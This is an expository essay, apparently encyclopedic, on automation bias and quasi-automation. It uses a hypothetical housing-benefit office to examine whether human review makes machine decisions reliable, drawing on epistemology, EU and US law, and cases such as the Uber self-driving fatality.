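# Automation bias and quasi-automation: how far human review makes machine outputs reliable to believe

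## What automation bias and quasi-automation are, and why they matter for belief

Automation bias is the tendency of people who work with an automated system to rely on its cues, or on the absence of a cue, instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. The classic experiments found it in pilots using simulators. Later ones found it in radiologists reading mammograms and in medical students prescribing drugs with software, as Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026). Quasi-automation is an arrangement in which a human formally approves a machine's outputs but has no real power to change them, so the machine's output is in effect the decision. The term comes from Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), which describes humans serving "as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated decision-making system".

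Both phenomena bear on the common assurance that a human has checked a machine's output. Organisations that use machines to score, sort or judge often assign a reviewer to check the outputs before anyone acts on them or believes them. Many people believe an output more firmly when they hear that a human has checked it. If the reviewer did not look, or could not have changed anything, that extra confidence may be unfounded.

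### An office that judges benefit claims

Suppose a public office pays a housing benefit. A program reads each claim form and the bank statements, leases and letters the claimant attached, then issues a verdict, grant or refuse, with a one-line reason. It also flags claims that look wrong, such as one where the address on the lease differs from the address on the form. A clerk sees the verdict on a screen and either confirms or changes it. She can open the documents with one click, but whether she has time to do so depends on how the office runs. The office then pays or refuses, and assures the claimant by letter that a member of staff has reviewed the decision.

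The clerk is the reviewer. She might be careful or careless, trusting or suspicious, and her employer might give her a whole afternoon for a difficult claim or almost no time. These differences separate the concepts that follow.

### Errors of commission and omission

In *Automation*, her final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka divides the mistakes that automation bias produces into two kinds. An error of commission is acting on a machine output that is wrong. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues observed this in 1992, when an automated checklist in a simulated engine fire recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. Most of the pilots did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not signal it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of an aircraft on autopilot that drifts from its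 assigned altitude without triggering an alert. The pilot does nothing, even though the altimeter visibly disagrees with the flight plan.

The clerk can make both kinds of error. If the program refuses a claim because it counted a single insurance payout as monthly income, the clerk makes an error of commission by confirming the refusal even though the bank statement shows only one payment. On another claim, the program fails to flag that the lease and the form carry different addresses, and the clerk makes an error of omission by letting the claim through because no flag appeared.

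The errors are only the visible results of the tendency. A clerk who confirms every verdict unread makes no mistakes in a week when the program makes none, but she still has the habit. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute a mistaken approval to automation bias only if evidence available to the reviewer contradicted the verdict. Without such evidence, the clerk was wrong only in the sense that the verdict she confirmed was false. Because a document can exist without being of any practical use, they add that the reviewer must be able to recognise the evidence as contradictory if she makes her best effort with the expertise her role calls for. The bank statement one click away meets this requirement, but a paper record that would take her a day to fetch from another town does not.

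### Complacency

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its real error rate calls for. A low rate of checking therefore doesn't by itself prove complacency. If a program almost never errs on a certain type of claim, a clerk who checks only a few of those claims may be using her time well. She becomes complacent if a rule change makes the program unreliable and she keeps checking at the same rate.

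Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on both and proposed a single model that explains them through attention. They found that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone who must steer, report a position and watch the gauges will give less attention to a gauge that a machine is already monitoring. Similar lapses of attention explain many of the errors people make with a decision aid.

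Usage still varies. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use "automation bias" for cases where the machine gives incorrect advice and "complacency" for cases where it fails to give advice. Skitka and Mosier count the errors people make in both cases as automation bias. This leaves "complacency" free to name the habit of checking too little, which leads to many of these errors. Their usage also fits the benefits office more easily, since a clerk with that habit will make either error depending on how the program fails.

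Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task to attend to. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) that found it, for example, in people interpreting an electrocardiogram with a computer's reading beside it. Divided attention is therefore one of several causes of the bias.

### Weak and strong automation bias

In the case of the insurance payout, the clerk might have confirmed the refusal without opening the bank statement. Jovchevski and colleagues call this weak automation bias, in which contrary evidence is at hand and the reviewer does not consult it. Or she might have opened the statement, seen a single payment, and thought the refusal looked mistaken, but confirmed it because the program is usually right. This is strong automation bias, in which the reviewer knows the contrary evidence and sets it aside. Skitka's account of commission errors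 already covered both people who follow a directive without verifying it and people who follow it despite contrary evidence.

The distinction matches two explanations in the research. Mosier and Skitka treat automation bias as a mental shortcut, in which people save effort by relying on a machine's cue instead of looking things up. This explains the weak form well but the strong form poorly, because a clerk who has read the statement has already done the work that the shortcut would have saved. The rival explanation is overtrust, meaning more trust in a system than its performance warrants. It readily explains the strong form, in which the clerk sees the conflict and gives the program's verdict too much weight. But bias in general does not seem to require overestimating the machine, since participants in one of Skitka's experiments followed wrong directives while rating the aid as less reliable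 than it was.

Jovchevski and colleagues attach different moral weight to the two forms. Weak bias resembles negligence, because the clerk ought to have looked. Strong bias involves what they call epistemic deference, treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source. They accept that deference may be rational when a system clearly outperforms people on a task that people cannot verify. They object when a reviewer has the contrary evidence in view, could judge from it that the output is wrong, and follows the output anyway. Someone might reply that a clerk who doubts her own reading is being sensible when she follows a program with a better record than hers, and much of the later disagreement concerns this reply.

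In practice, the two forms are hard to tell apart from outside. The office's log might record that the clerk opened the bank statement, but not whether she took in what it showed. Jovchevski and colleagues note that Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people who commit such errors give the contrary information too little weight or fail to absorb it at all. The difference still matters, because requiring clerks to open every document may reduce weak bias but has no obvious effect on a clerk who reads the documents and then defers.

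### Quasi-automation, and how it differs from automation bias

Automation bias lies in how the reviewer thinks, while quasi-automation lies in the conditions she works under, including how long she has, what she can see, whether she may change a verdict and what happens to her if she does. Either can occur without the other.

Suppose a clerk has ample time and can open every document, and her manager has told her that she may overturn any verdict she thinks is mistaken without penalty. She reads the bank statement and notices the single payment, but she confirms the refusal because she supposes the program has picked up something she missed. This is automation bias without quasi-automation, because she was free to decide for herself and deferred to the program anyway.

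Her colleague at the next desk is a case of quasi-automation without automation bias. He has worked with software for years and trusts none of it, but the office gives him five seconds for each claim, which is only enough time to read the program's verdict and press a key. With a few minutes he would have found the insurance payout. Instead, he confirms the refusal. His judgement of the program may be sound, but it cannot affect the outcome.

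Jovchevski and colleagues similarly exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload from automation bias. They apply this distinction to Lavender, a system that produced lists of potential targets for the Israeli military in Gaza. One commentator had cited Lavender as an instance of automation bias, based on reports that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on a target before approving it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that, to the extent that the analysts lacked time to verify, the errors are examples of wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias. The distinction matters for blame, because a diagnosis of bias places the fault in the analyst's thinking. It matters as much for fixing the problem, because training in scepticism would not help the clerk who is already sceptical but has only five seconds.

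A reviewer's power to overrule a machine comes in degrees. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were especially good at predicting behaviour but preferred to use them anyway, because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. They keep the legal authority to go against the tool, but using it has become riskier for them. An office can similarly discourage disagreement by requiring a written justification for changing a verdict but not for confirming it. A clerk is still allowed to disagree, but has reason to do so rarely. Whether this counts as quasi-automation depends on how difficult disagreeing must become before the reviewer no longer has real power to do it. Wagner himself describes systems as more or less likely to be quasi-automated.

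A review process that makes disagreeing harder than agreeing can also change how reviewers think. They lose practice in judging for themselves and may come to trust their own judgement less, until they no longer have objections to raise. Interface design can have a similar effect. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in users as highly trained as pilots.

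Automation bias and quasi-automation also leave similar records. Wagner treats very rare disagreement as one sign among several of quasi-automation. But the override rate, which is the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, will be low for the over-trusting clerk with ample time, for the sceptic with five seconds, and for a diligent clerk who reads every page but works with a program that is hardly ever wrong. To tell these reviewers apart, we also need to know how each one handled the outputs that were wrong, and whether she could have acted differently.

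### Reliability and justified belief

To ask whether a human check gives anyone a reason to believe an output, one needs some account of what makes a belief justified. Process reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified when the process that formed it mostly yields true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman set it out in 1979. Perception, memory and careful reasoning produce mostly true beliefs, and people ordinarily regard the results as justified; wishful thinking and guesswork do not, and people do not. In its simplest form the measure is a ratio:

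reliability = true beliefs that the process forms ÷ all beliefs that the process forms

The ratio required for reliability is vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), it need not reach 1 but must exceed 0.5, presumably by a wide margin. The ratio also depends on the range of evaluation, which is the set of cases counted. This range can cover only what a process does in the actual world, or it can include what the process would do in circumstances that have not arisen. The same process can look reliable over one range and unreliable over another. This matters to the benefits office because a program with a good record on ordinary claims may do badly on unusual ones.

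Two rates describe what a reviewer contributes to the ratio. The correct approval rate is the share of right outputs she approves, and the false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs she approves. If she approves everything, both rates are 100%, and anyone who believes the outputs because she approved them will be right exactly as often as the program is. Her approval makes an output more likely to be right only if she approves a smaller share of wrong outputs than of right ones.

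On this theory, a biased belief can still be justified. If the program is accurate enough, a clerk who copies its verdicts without reading the files will hold mostly true beliefs, and a reliabilist has some reason to call them justified. "Bias" may then be the wrong word for her habit. Jovchevski and colleagues describe two ways philosophers use the word. Gabbrielle Johnson treats biases as assumptions that help a mind reach a conclusion when the evidence leaves several open, and she does not consider them objectionable in themselves. For Thomas Kelly, bias involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Whether the clerk is biased in Kelly's sense depends on which norm applies. She plainly breaks a norm of looking at the file, but perhaps not a norm of forming beliefs in a way that yields mostly truths.

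### Three believers

A single verdict can give rise to beliefs in three places, and they come about by different processes.

The reviewer may come to believe that the claimant is not entitled to the benefit, based on the verdict on the screen and whatever she has read in the file. She may also approve the verdict without believing it. A sceptical reviewer with five seconds per claim has no opinion on most of the claims he confirms, though each keystroke is recorded as agreement.

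The organisation has no mind of its own, but it believes a verdict in the weaker sense that its staff treat the files as correct when they stop payments, answer complaints and compile statistics. They act on what the clerk entered, whatever the clerk was thinking. Managers may also infer that the program's verdicts are good because clerks seldom change them. That inference is circular if the clerks were copying the verdicts or had no time to do anything else, because the program's own output is then the evidence for its accuracy.

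The outsider is anyone who learns only that a human checked the decision, such as the claimant, a tribunal, an auditor or a journalist. Such a person is likely to form one belief about the claim and another about the procedure, that somebody considered the case and could have decided it differently. In the office that allows five seconds per case, the belief about the procedure is always false, even when the refusal was correct.

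On Goldman's theory, when a process such as inference takes earlier beliefs as its input, its conclusions are justified only if those beliefs were justified too. Goldman had the beliefs of a single person in mind. A sceptic could resist extending the principle along the chain from clerk to office to claimant, particularly as the clerk may have no belief to pass on. But if the principle does extend, the outsider may reason sensibly from "a person checked this" to "this is probably right" and still hold an unjustified belief, because its justification depends on how the clerk did the check, which she has not seen.

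There are four views on the value of the check at that desk. Defenders of human review hold that it makes machine outputs more trustworthy, because people can catch machines' mistakes and the two together may err less than either alone. Wagner and other critics of token review hold that a reviewer without real power adds nothing to the output and hides who, or what, made the decision. A third group holds that a belief taken from a reliable machine is already justified, whether or not anyone has checked it. Others argue that a reviewer who defers to a usually correct machine is responding rationally to its record, so it is a mistake to call her biased.

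## The view that human review makes machine outputs more trustworthy

Defenders of human review start from the fact that people and machines make different kinds of errors. In Wagner's example, automated cars typically err by misidentifying what their sensors detect, while human drivers typically err because they cannot keep their attention on the road for long periods. In the benefits office, the program mistakes a single insurance payout for monthly income, which a clerk who read the bank statement would be unlikely to do. The clerk misses a line on a form late in the afternoon because of tiredness, which does not affect the program.

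An example with invented figures shows how much this could help. Suppose the program judges 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong, and a clerk who judges the same claims without seeing the program's verdicts gets 100 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on about 5 claims. They agree on 860 claims, and 855 of those shared verdicts are right. That is over 99%, compared with 95% for the program alone and 90% for the clerk alone. A verdict that both reach separately therefore deserves more confidence than a verdict from either one, even though the clerk is less accurate than the program.

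The result depends on the clerk judging independently of the program. If she sees "refuse" on the screen before she opens the file, she may read it for reasons to refuse and start to repeat the program's mistakes. A well-forged lease could also lead both to the wrong answer. Wagner points out that people also find machine errors very hard to predict because they are unlike human ones. A clerk who has spent years correcting junior colleagues knows what mistakes tired people make, but that experience won't lead her to suspect that the program has misread an insurance payout.

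### Facts the program never had

A reviewer can also improve on a program without being a good judge in general, if she knows something relevant that the program wasn't given. Suppose a large employer in the town pays its staff every four weeks. Once a year, two wages arrive in the same calendar month, and the program treats this as a jump in income and refuses the claim. A clerk who knows how the employer pays its staff would see at once that the extra wage comes from the pay schedule and not from a raise.

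Unions and professional associations in the United States use this argument to support laws that let workers overrule software. Khan (2026) reports in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* that they insist front-line workers have instincts that go beyond the data a system receives and its predictive power.

An older argument is that people have abilities that machines lack altogether. In 1951 Paul Fitts published a list of which tasks people do better and which machines do better, and designers still use it to divide work between them. Wagner quotes Fitts's remark that the "nebulous ability we call judgment" seemed unique to humans, and a later Council of Europe study that describes discretion as something that "cannot be automated". A list from 1951 is poor evidence of what programs can do today. The argument from missing facts is stronger, because even a very capable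 program cannot weigh a fact it has no way to obtain.

The advantage of a clerk's local knowledge can shrink. If the office gives the program the employer's pay calendar, the clerk has nothing to add on that point. Local knowledge can also be mistaken or prejudiced, as when a clerk is sure that tenants on a certain street cheat. And she can use what she knows only if she has time to connect it with the claim she is reviewing.

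### Stopping a decision and answering for it

Other reasons for keeping a human involved have little to do with accuracy. Charles Billings, who argued in 1991 for what he called human-centred automation, wrote that the operator "retains the responsibility for management and direction of the automation". A claimant whose rent is due in a few days needs someone who can quickly stop a mistaken refusal. She may also want an official to hear her side, give reasons, and answer for the decision if it is wrong.

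These are good reasons to have a person in charge, but they don't by themselves make any particular verdict more likely to be true. An office could satisfy them with a well-run appeals desk even if nobody read the initial verdicts. Appeals improve reliability only indirectly, when successful ones correct individual errors and the office uses them to find where the program fails. Laws on automated decisions draw on both kinds of reason, often without separating them.

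### Article 22 and the "token gesture"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Under its *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, people have the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. Organisations may take such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person keeps "the right to obtain human intervention", to express a point of view and to contest the decision.

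The prohibition thus does not apply to a decision if a person takes a real part in making it. If the decision is fully automated, the law requires a person to be available afterwards.

Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's data protection regulators state in joint guidance that an organisation cannot avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement", so having a clerk press a key after every verdict would not exempt an office. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The guidance counts the denial of housing benefit among decisions with legal effects, so this test would apply to the benefits office.

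A clerk who has five seconds per claim fails the regulators' test because he cannot consider the relevant data in that time. It is less clear whether a clerk who has a whole afternoon but always defers to the machine passes. She has the authority and competence to change its results, but she never changes them, and the regulators also treat a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's results "without any actual influence on the result". An inspector would have to decide whether influence means the power to change results or a record of having changed some.

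### When a score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) extended Article 22 to an earlier stage of decision-making in a case about credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

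In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases". The CJEU said that treating the score as mere preparation would create "a risk of circumventing Article 22" of the GDPR. The credit agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

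The score therefore still fell under Article 22, even though a bank employee was involved at the end of the process. If the benefits office bought its verdicts from an outside company and almost always followed them, the company might be making an automated decision with each verdict. It is less certain that the same reasoning covers an office that runs its own program, because the CJEU tied its concern about circumvention to a situation with three parties.

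Neither a low override rate nor the fact that staff draw strongly on a score shows whether they copied the score or studied each application. The judges based their ruling on how far the score determined the outcome and did not examine how carefully bank staff had reviewed the applications.

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and adopted a test of "meaningful human involvement" in 2025. According to *Article 22A*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's unofficial copy of the provision, anyone judging whether a person's involvement was meaningful must weigh several factors, including how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their economic situation. Presumably, the more a program's evaluation settles a claim, the more an office will have to show about what its clerk contributed.

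Regulators are still working out what human oversight requires in practice. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor on how to make oversight "meaningful" and "effective". The report is not legally binding.

### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on both providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. The Act's current rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and halt the system with a "stop"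 button or something similar.

Article 14 also names automation bias. A provider must enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. This is a modest duty, since the clerk might learn from an on-screen warning that people tend to over-rely on programs and still confirm the next refusal without opening the bank statement.

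Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. The benefits office illustrates the problem with context, because it sets the clerk's daily quota and the company that built the program may have no say.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Checking separately keeps one reviewer's mistakes from influencing the other, as the argument from different errors requires. But both reviewers start from the machine's match, which could lead them to make the same mistake. The requirement also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border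 control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it moves most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* includes systems that govern access to essential services in this group, which would very probably cover a program that judges benefit claims. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Until the oversight duties apply, Article 22 of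 the GDPR remains the main EU rule on what the clerk's review must amount to.

### State rules in the United States

American legislators have written many separate rules, most of them for a single sector. Khan sorts them into four types by how much human involvement they require. The lightest require only some human review. For example, a 2025 Virginia law forbids leaving critical criminal justice decisions to AI without "human involvement". Some bills excuse a business from disclosing that it used AI if a person has reviewed the result, so a quick glance can serve as what Khan calls an "escape clause".

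Other bills would give workers control over the system. One California bill would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version would also have banned performance metrics that might pressure them into accepting the model's recommendations. Without that ban, which was dropped, a worker may have the right to override the model but miss her targets if she does.

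A third type of rule requires the reviewer to investigate independently. Under another California bill, an employer could use an algorithm's recommendation to help decide whether to dismiss a worker only if a human reviewer had gathered her own evidence about that worker. Of these rules, this one is closest to the separate judgement in the example of the 1,000 claims, although the reviewer may still see the recommendation first.

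The last type reserves certain tasks for people or bars algorithms from them. Texas, for instance, prohibits the use of algorithms to deny healthcare benefits. Washington instead requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. Both states want to prevent wrongful denials, but only Washington's law depends on how well the physician reviews the decision.

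### What effective oversight requires

Legal terms such as "meaningful" and "effectively" leave open much of what human oversight requires in practice. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), who work in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, try to specify this in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. By this standard, an office cannot show that its oversight works just by having a clerk in the reviewing role.

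Human oversight can have three aims, each more demanding than the last. The first, which Gaube and colleagues call handover, is for a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when the program reports that it cannot read a handwritten lease. The second, error detection, is harder because the clerk must find wrong verdicts that look exactly like right ones. The third, synergy, requires her to correct the wrong verdicts and leave the right ones alone, well enough that she and the program together do better than either would alone. Other researchers call this complementarity and have measured how often people and machines achieve it.

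To detect errors, a reviewer must have access to the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. The clerk must have the bank statement, spot that the payout appears only once, and understand that a single payout is not a monthly income. She must then be able to act. Gaube and colleagues include authority, skill, and willingness in this ability. They also consider how much effort and cost an intervention involves, which would include having to justify each override in writing.

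The framework also spreads the work among several people. Someone corrects individual outputs as they appear, someone else watches for patterns across many cases, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. If a clerk misses the insurance error on one claim, an analyst might still notice that refusals involving insurance payouts often fail on appeal, and have the program corrected. This is a strength of the defenders' position, since it doesn't rely on one person staying alert all day. But extra people can weaken a check. In a hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that responsibility would be blurred between two designated overseers. The same could happen under the AI Act's two-person rule if each reviewer counts on the other to look closely.

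Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, that productivity targets may reward quick acceptance, and that relying on AI may erode the expertise overseers need. They also cite Ben Green, a critic of laws that require human oversight, who warns that having overseers may create only an illusion of control. They applied their template for documenting oversight to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This clarified who was responsible for what, but they did not measure whether reviewers then caught more errors.

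### The assumption about right and wrong outputs

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, psychology's term for telling cases that contain a signal from cases that do not when the evidence is uncertain. For the clerk, the signal is any indication that a verdict is wrong. Her performance depends on how well she can tell wrong verdicts from right ones, which is separate from how readily she rejects verdicts. A manager who urges her to be more sceptical may only lead her to reject more verdicts of both kinds.

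The view that review makes outputs more trustworthy therefore assumes that reviewers reject wrong outputs markedly more often than right ones. A small difference may not be enough. Using the earlier figures, suppose the clerk judges all 1,000 claims separately and overrules the program whenever she disagrees with it. She rejects 45 of its 50 wrong verdicts (90%) and 95 of its 950 right ones (10%). The verdicts she approves are then very reliable, but the office now issues 100 wrong decisions instead of the program's 50, because she overturns more right verdicts than wrong ones. The program gives 19 right verdicts for every wrong one, so her overrides reduce total errors only if she rejects wrong verdicts at more than 19 times the rate of right ones.

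A defender can reply that the office could send the 140 claims on which the clerk and the program disagree to a senior colleague with time to investigate. Since 45 of the program's 50 mistakes are among them, a careful colleague could remove most of the errors while reading only a seventh of the files. This is a good design, but it works only if the first clerk disagrees with wrong verdicts far more often than with right ones. If she copies the program, no claims reach her colleague, and if she disagrees at random, the claims her colleague receives are no more likely to contain errors than the rest.

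Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 requires an office to find out how often its reviewers reject wrong outputs or right ones. An office can document a clerk's authority, training and access to the files without knowing either rate. To estimate them, it would need claims whose correct answers it had established without relying on the clerk or the program.

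## The view that a token reviewer adds nothing and hides who decides

Critics of token review doubt that many reviewers get the chance to read every file and reach their own answer, as the clerk did in the example of the 1,000 claims. They think that if a reviewer could not realistically have withheld approval, the approval does not change how reliable the output is, and it makes it harder to find out who, or what, made the decision.

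### Three reviewers with seconds to decide

Wagner draws his argument from three kinds of work, one of which is supervising a partly self-driving car. The law usually requires a driver in the car who is ready to take over when the software fails. Studies he cites found that a driver needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control, which is longer than many emergencies allow. Ordinary drivers also have no training in taking over from an autopilot. Wagner concludes that the driver's presence serves to reassure the public and to give the law someone to hold liable.

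Border police use software that combines airline booking records with social media data to estimate how likely each passenger is to be, say, a drug smuggler. In theory an officer may ignore any of the software's tips. But according to Frontex, the EU's border agency, a guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner doubts that officers get much longer to weigh a tip. From conversations with people who know the system, he thinks officers are highly unlikely to ignore one, partly because the police use searches to calibrate the software and so learn something even when a search finds nothing. Officers can adjust the software later, for example to count whether a passenger paid cash for the ticket, but that doesn't help a person they have already searched.

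Wagner's last case is Facebook's content moderators, who had a few seconds to judge each post. Many were low-paid workers in the Philippines who handled thousands of cases a day. Software selected which complaints reached them, and other software checked their answers for consistency. Wagner accepts that Facebook may have needed people for work it could not yet automate, but he suspects it also employed them to give the impression of human judgement where there was very little.

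The evidence for these cases is uneven. The takeover times come from research on drivers, but the 12-second figure is for border checks in general, and the claim about what officers do with tips rests on private conversations. The motive attributed to Facebook is a guess. Wagner doesn't report how many wrong outputs any of these reviewers approved. He shows that they had little time to judge, so it is reasonable to infer, though not certain, that they corrected little.

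### Seven criteria, applied to the benefits office

Wagner offers seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. The table applies them to a badly run version of the benefits office.

| Criterion | Sign of quasi-automation | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The reviewer has little time for each case | The clerk has five seconds per claim |
| Qualification | The reviewer lacks the skills the task needs | The clerk has no training in the rules on income |
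| Liability | The reviewer carries heavy legal liability if the system fails | The clerk answers personally for wrongful refusals |
| Support | The reviewer gets little help with demanding work | The clerk has no breaks and nobody to consult |
| Adaptation | The reviewer must adapt to the system | The program sets the order and pace of the claims |
| Information | The reviewer cannot see everything relevant | The screen shows the verdict but not the bank statement |
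| Agency | The reviewer lacks authority to change outputs, or hardly ever uses it | The clerk may change verdicts but almost never does |

Wagner sets no thresholds or weights for the criteria, so two inspectors could judge the same office differently. The criteria also matter in different ways. A clerk who lacks any one of time, skill, information or authority cannot correct a verdict, while poor support and a rigid system only make good review harder. Liability doesn't affect what the clerk can do. It suggests why the office wants her there, but only when her control is weak, since a surgeon also carries heavy liability for decisions that are entirely her own.

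It is also unclear how much each condition matters in practice. In *Crediting Humans*, a study of consumer lending, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) write that we lack empirical understanding of the real-world conditions that affect decisions people and automated systems make together.

In *Humans in the loop*, an editorial introducing a collection of articles, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) ask what options reviewers have, what data they see, whether they have enough time, and what accountability and liability they bear. The question about options is the main addition to Wagner's earlier work. A clerk who can only grant or refuse may confirm a doubtful refusal because she cannot ask the claimant for an explanation. They also urge designers to move beyond simple "human approval" towards arrangements in which people and systems make up for each other's weaknesses, which is close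 to what defenders of human review want. The editorial adds no new measurements, however, and one of the articles it introduces found that oversight in social care, aviation and driver monitoring was neither easy to define nor well implemented.

### When a signature switches off the rules

Many laws on automated decisions apply only if no person takes part. Wagner argues that an organisation can therefore avoid them by adding a reviewer, even one who can only approve. A claimant might then lose a right to an explanation that she would have had if the organisation had openly let the program decide. The EU regulators' test for token gestures and the CJEU's later ruling on credit scores both make this harder but still possible, because a regulator must find out what the reviewer actually does. The organisation's log may show only that the reviewer approved.

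Wagner also objects to what he calls binary liability, the assumption that either a person or a machine must be at fault. Once the clerk has signed, a wrongful refusal counts as her mistake and nobody has much reason to examine the program. By his account, border officers were personally liable for mistaken searches, while no legal framework made the software's developers liable for its errors.

Wagner proposes extending the rules for full automation to quasi-automation, and matching a person's liability to her control. His model is aviation, where EU rules on reporting incidents call for a "just culture", in which staff are not punished for mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but are punished for gross negligence. He favours this approach because it focuses attention on fixing the system that produced the mistake.

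### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the human operator in such arrangements a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, the operator protects the technical system and the company behind it by taking the blame for a failure.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, take up Elish's idea and examine the first recorded death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, in March 2018. Uber was testing the car with an employee in the driver's seat, who had to keep both hands hovering over the wheel without touching it. For 19 minutes the employee had nothing to do. The software then detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but its designers had not prepared it for people crossing the road away from a crossing, and it spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her as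 a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the employee bore the criminal and civil liability, and Uber was not held legally accountable.

The employee was partly at fault. Investigators found that the employee had been looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and someone watching the road might have braked before the software gave its warning. But Uber had created a job in which attention was likely to lapse and then relied on that attention for safety, so the employee could be at fault and still take blame that belonged to others.

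Chiodo and colleagues also propose a formal test for token roles. They model the machine as a program that stops at certain points for a person to answer a question. A question is "real" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs, and the option of halting everything doesn't count. If none of the questions is real, the person's role is "trivial monitoring". A clerk who can only confirm a refusal or freeze the claim would have this role, and Chiodo and colleagues classify Uber's employee the same way.

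This test measures only formal power. The sceptic with five seconds per claim answers a real question if one of his keys changes the verdict, even though he has no basis for choosing which key to press. Chiodo and colleagues address his problem separately, listing insufficient reaction time among the ways oversight fails. They also accept that someone who can only halt a machine may play a crucial safety role, which counts against the claim that such a person never adds anything.

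If the clerk and the program exchange questions and answers many times before reaching a verdict, an observer can see more of the reasons for it but will find it harder to say whose contribution caused a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable. Wagner's remedy, giving people more agency, may therefore improve decisions without making it clearer who is responsible for them.

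### Apparent and actual involvement

*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) examines what happens when an assurance like the one in the office's letter to claimants is false. It distinguishes whether a person has meaningful influence over a decision from whether a person appears to. In an ordinary court hearing, a judge decides and is seen to decide. In a lottery, no person decides or appears to. Sometimes people secretly do work that customers attribute to a machine, which the paper calls "faux automation".

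They call the reverse case, in which a person seems to decide but does not, "skeuomorphic humanity". A skeuomorph is a feature of an older technology that survives as an ornament, like the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. Their example is a clerk at a vehicle registration office who insists on a paper insurance card and has no authority to make an exception. They equate this category with Wagner's quasi-automation.

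They identify harm to individuals and to public debate. The person at the counter pleads with a clerk who cannot help, and a claimant who has read the office's letter might likewise write back to explain her insurance payout, expecting someone to consider her explanation. Voters who believe that clerks judge benefit claims have no reason to ask whether they want a program to do it. The office therefore avoids that question, even though voters might approve.

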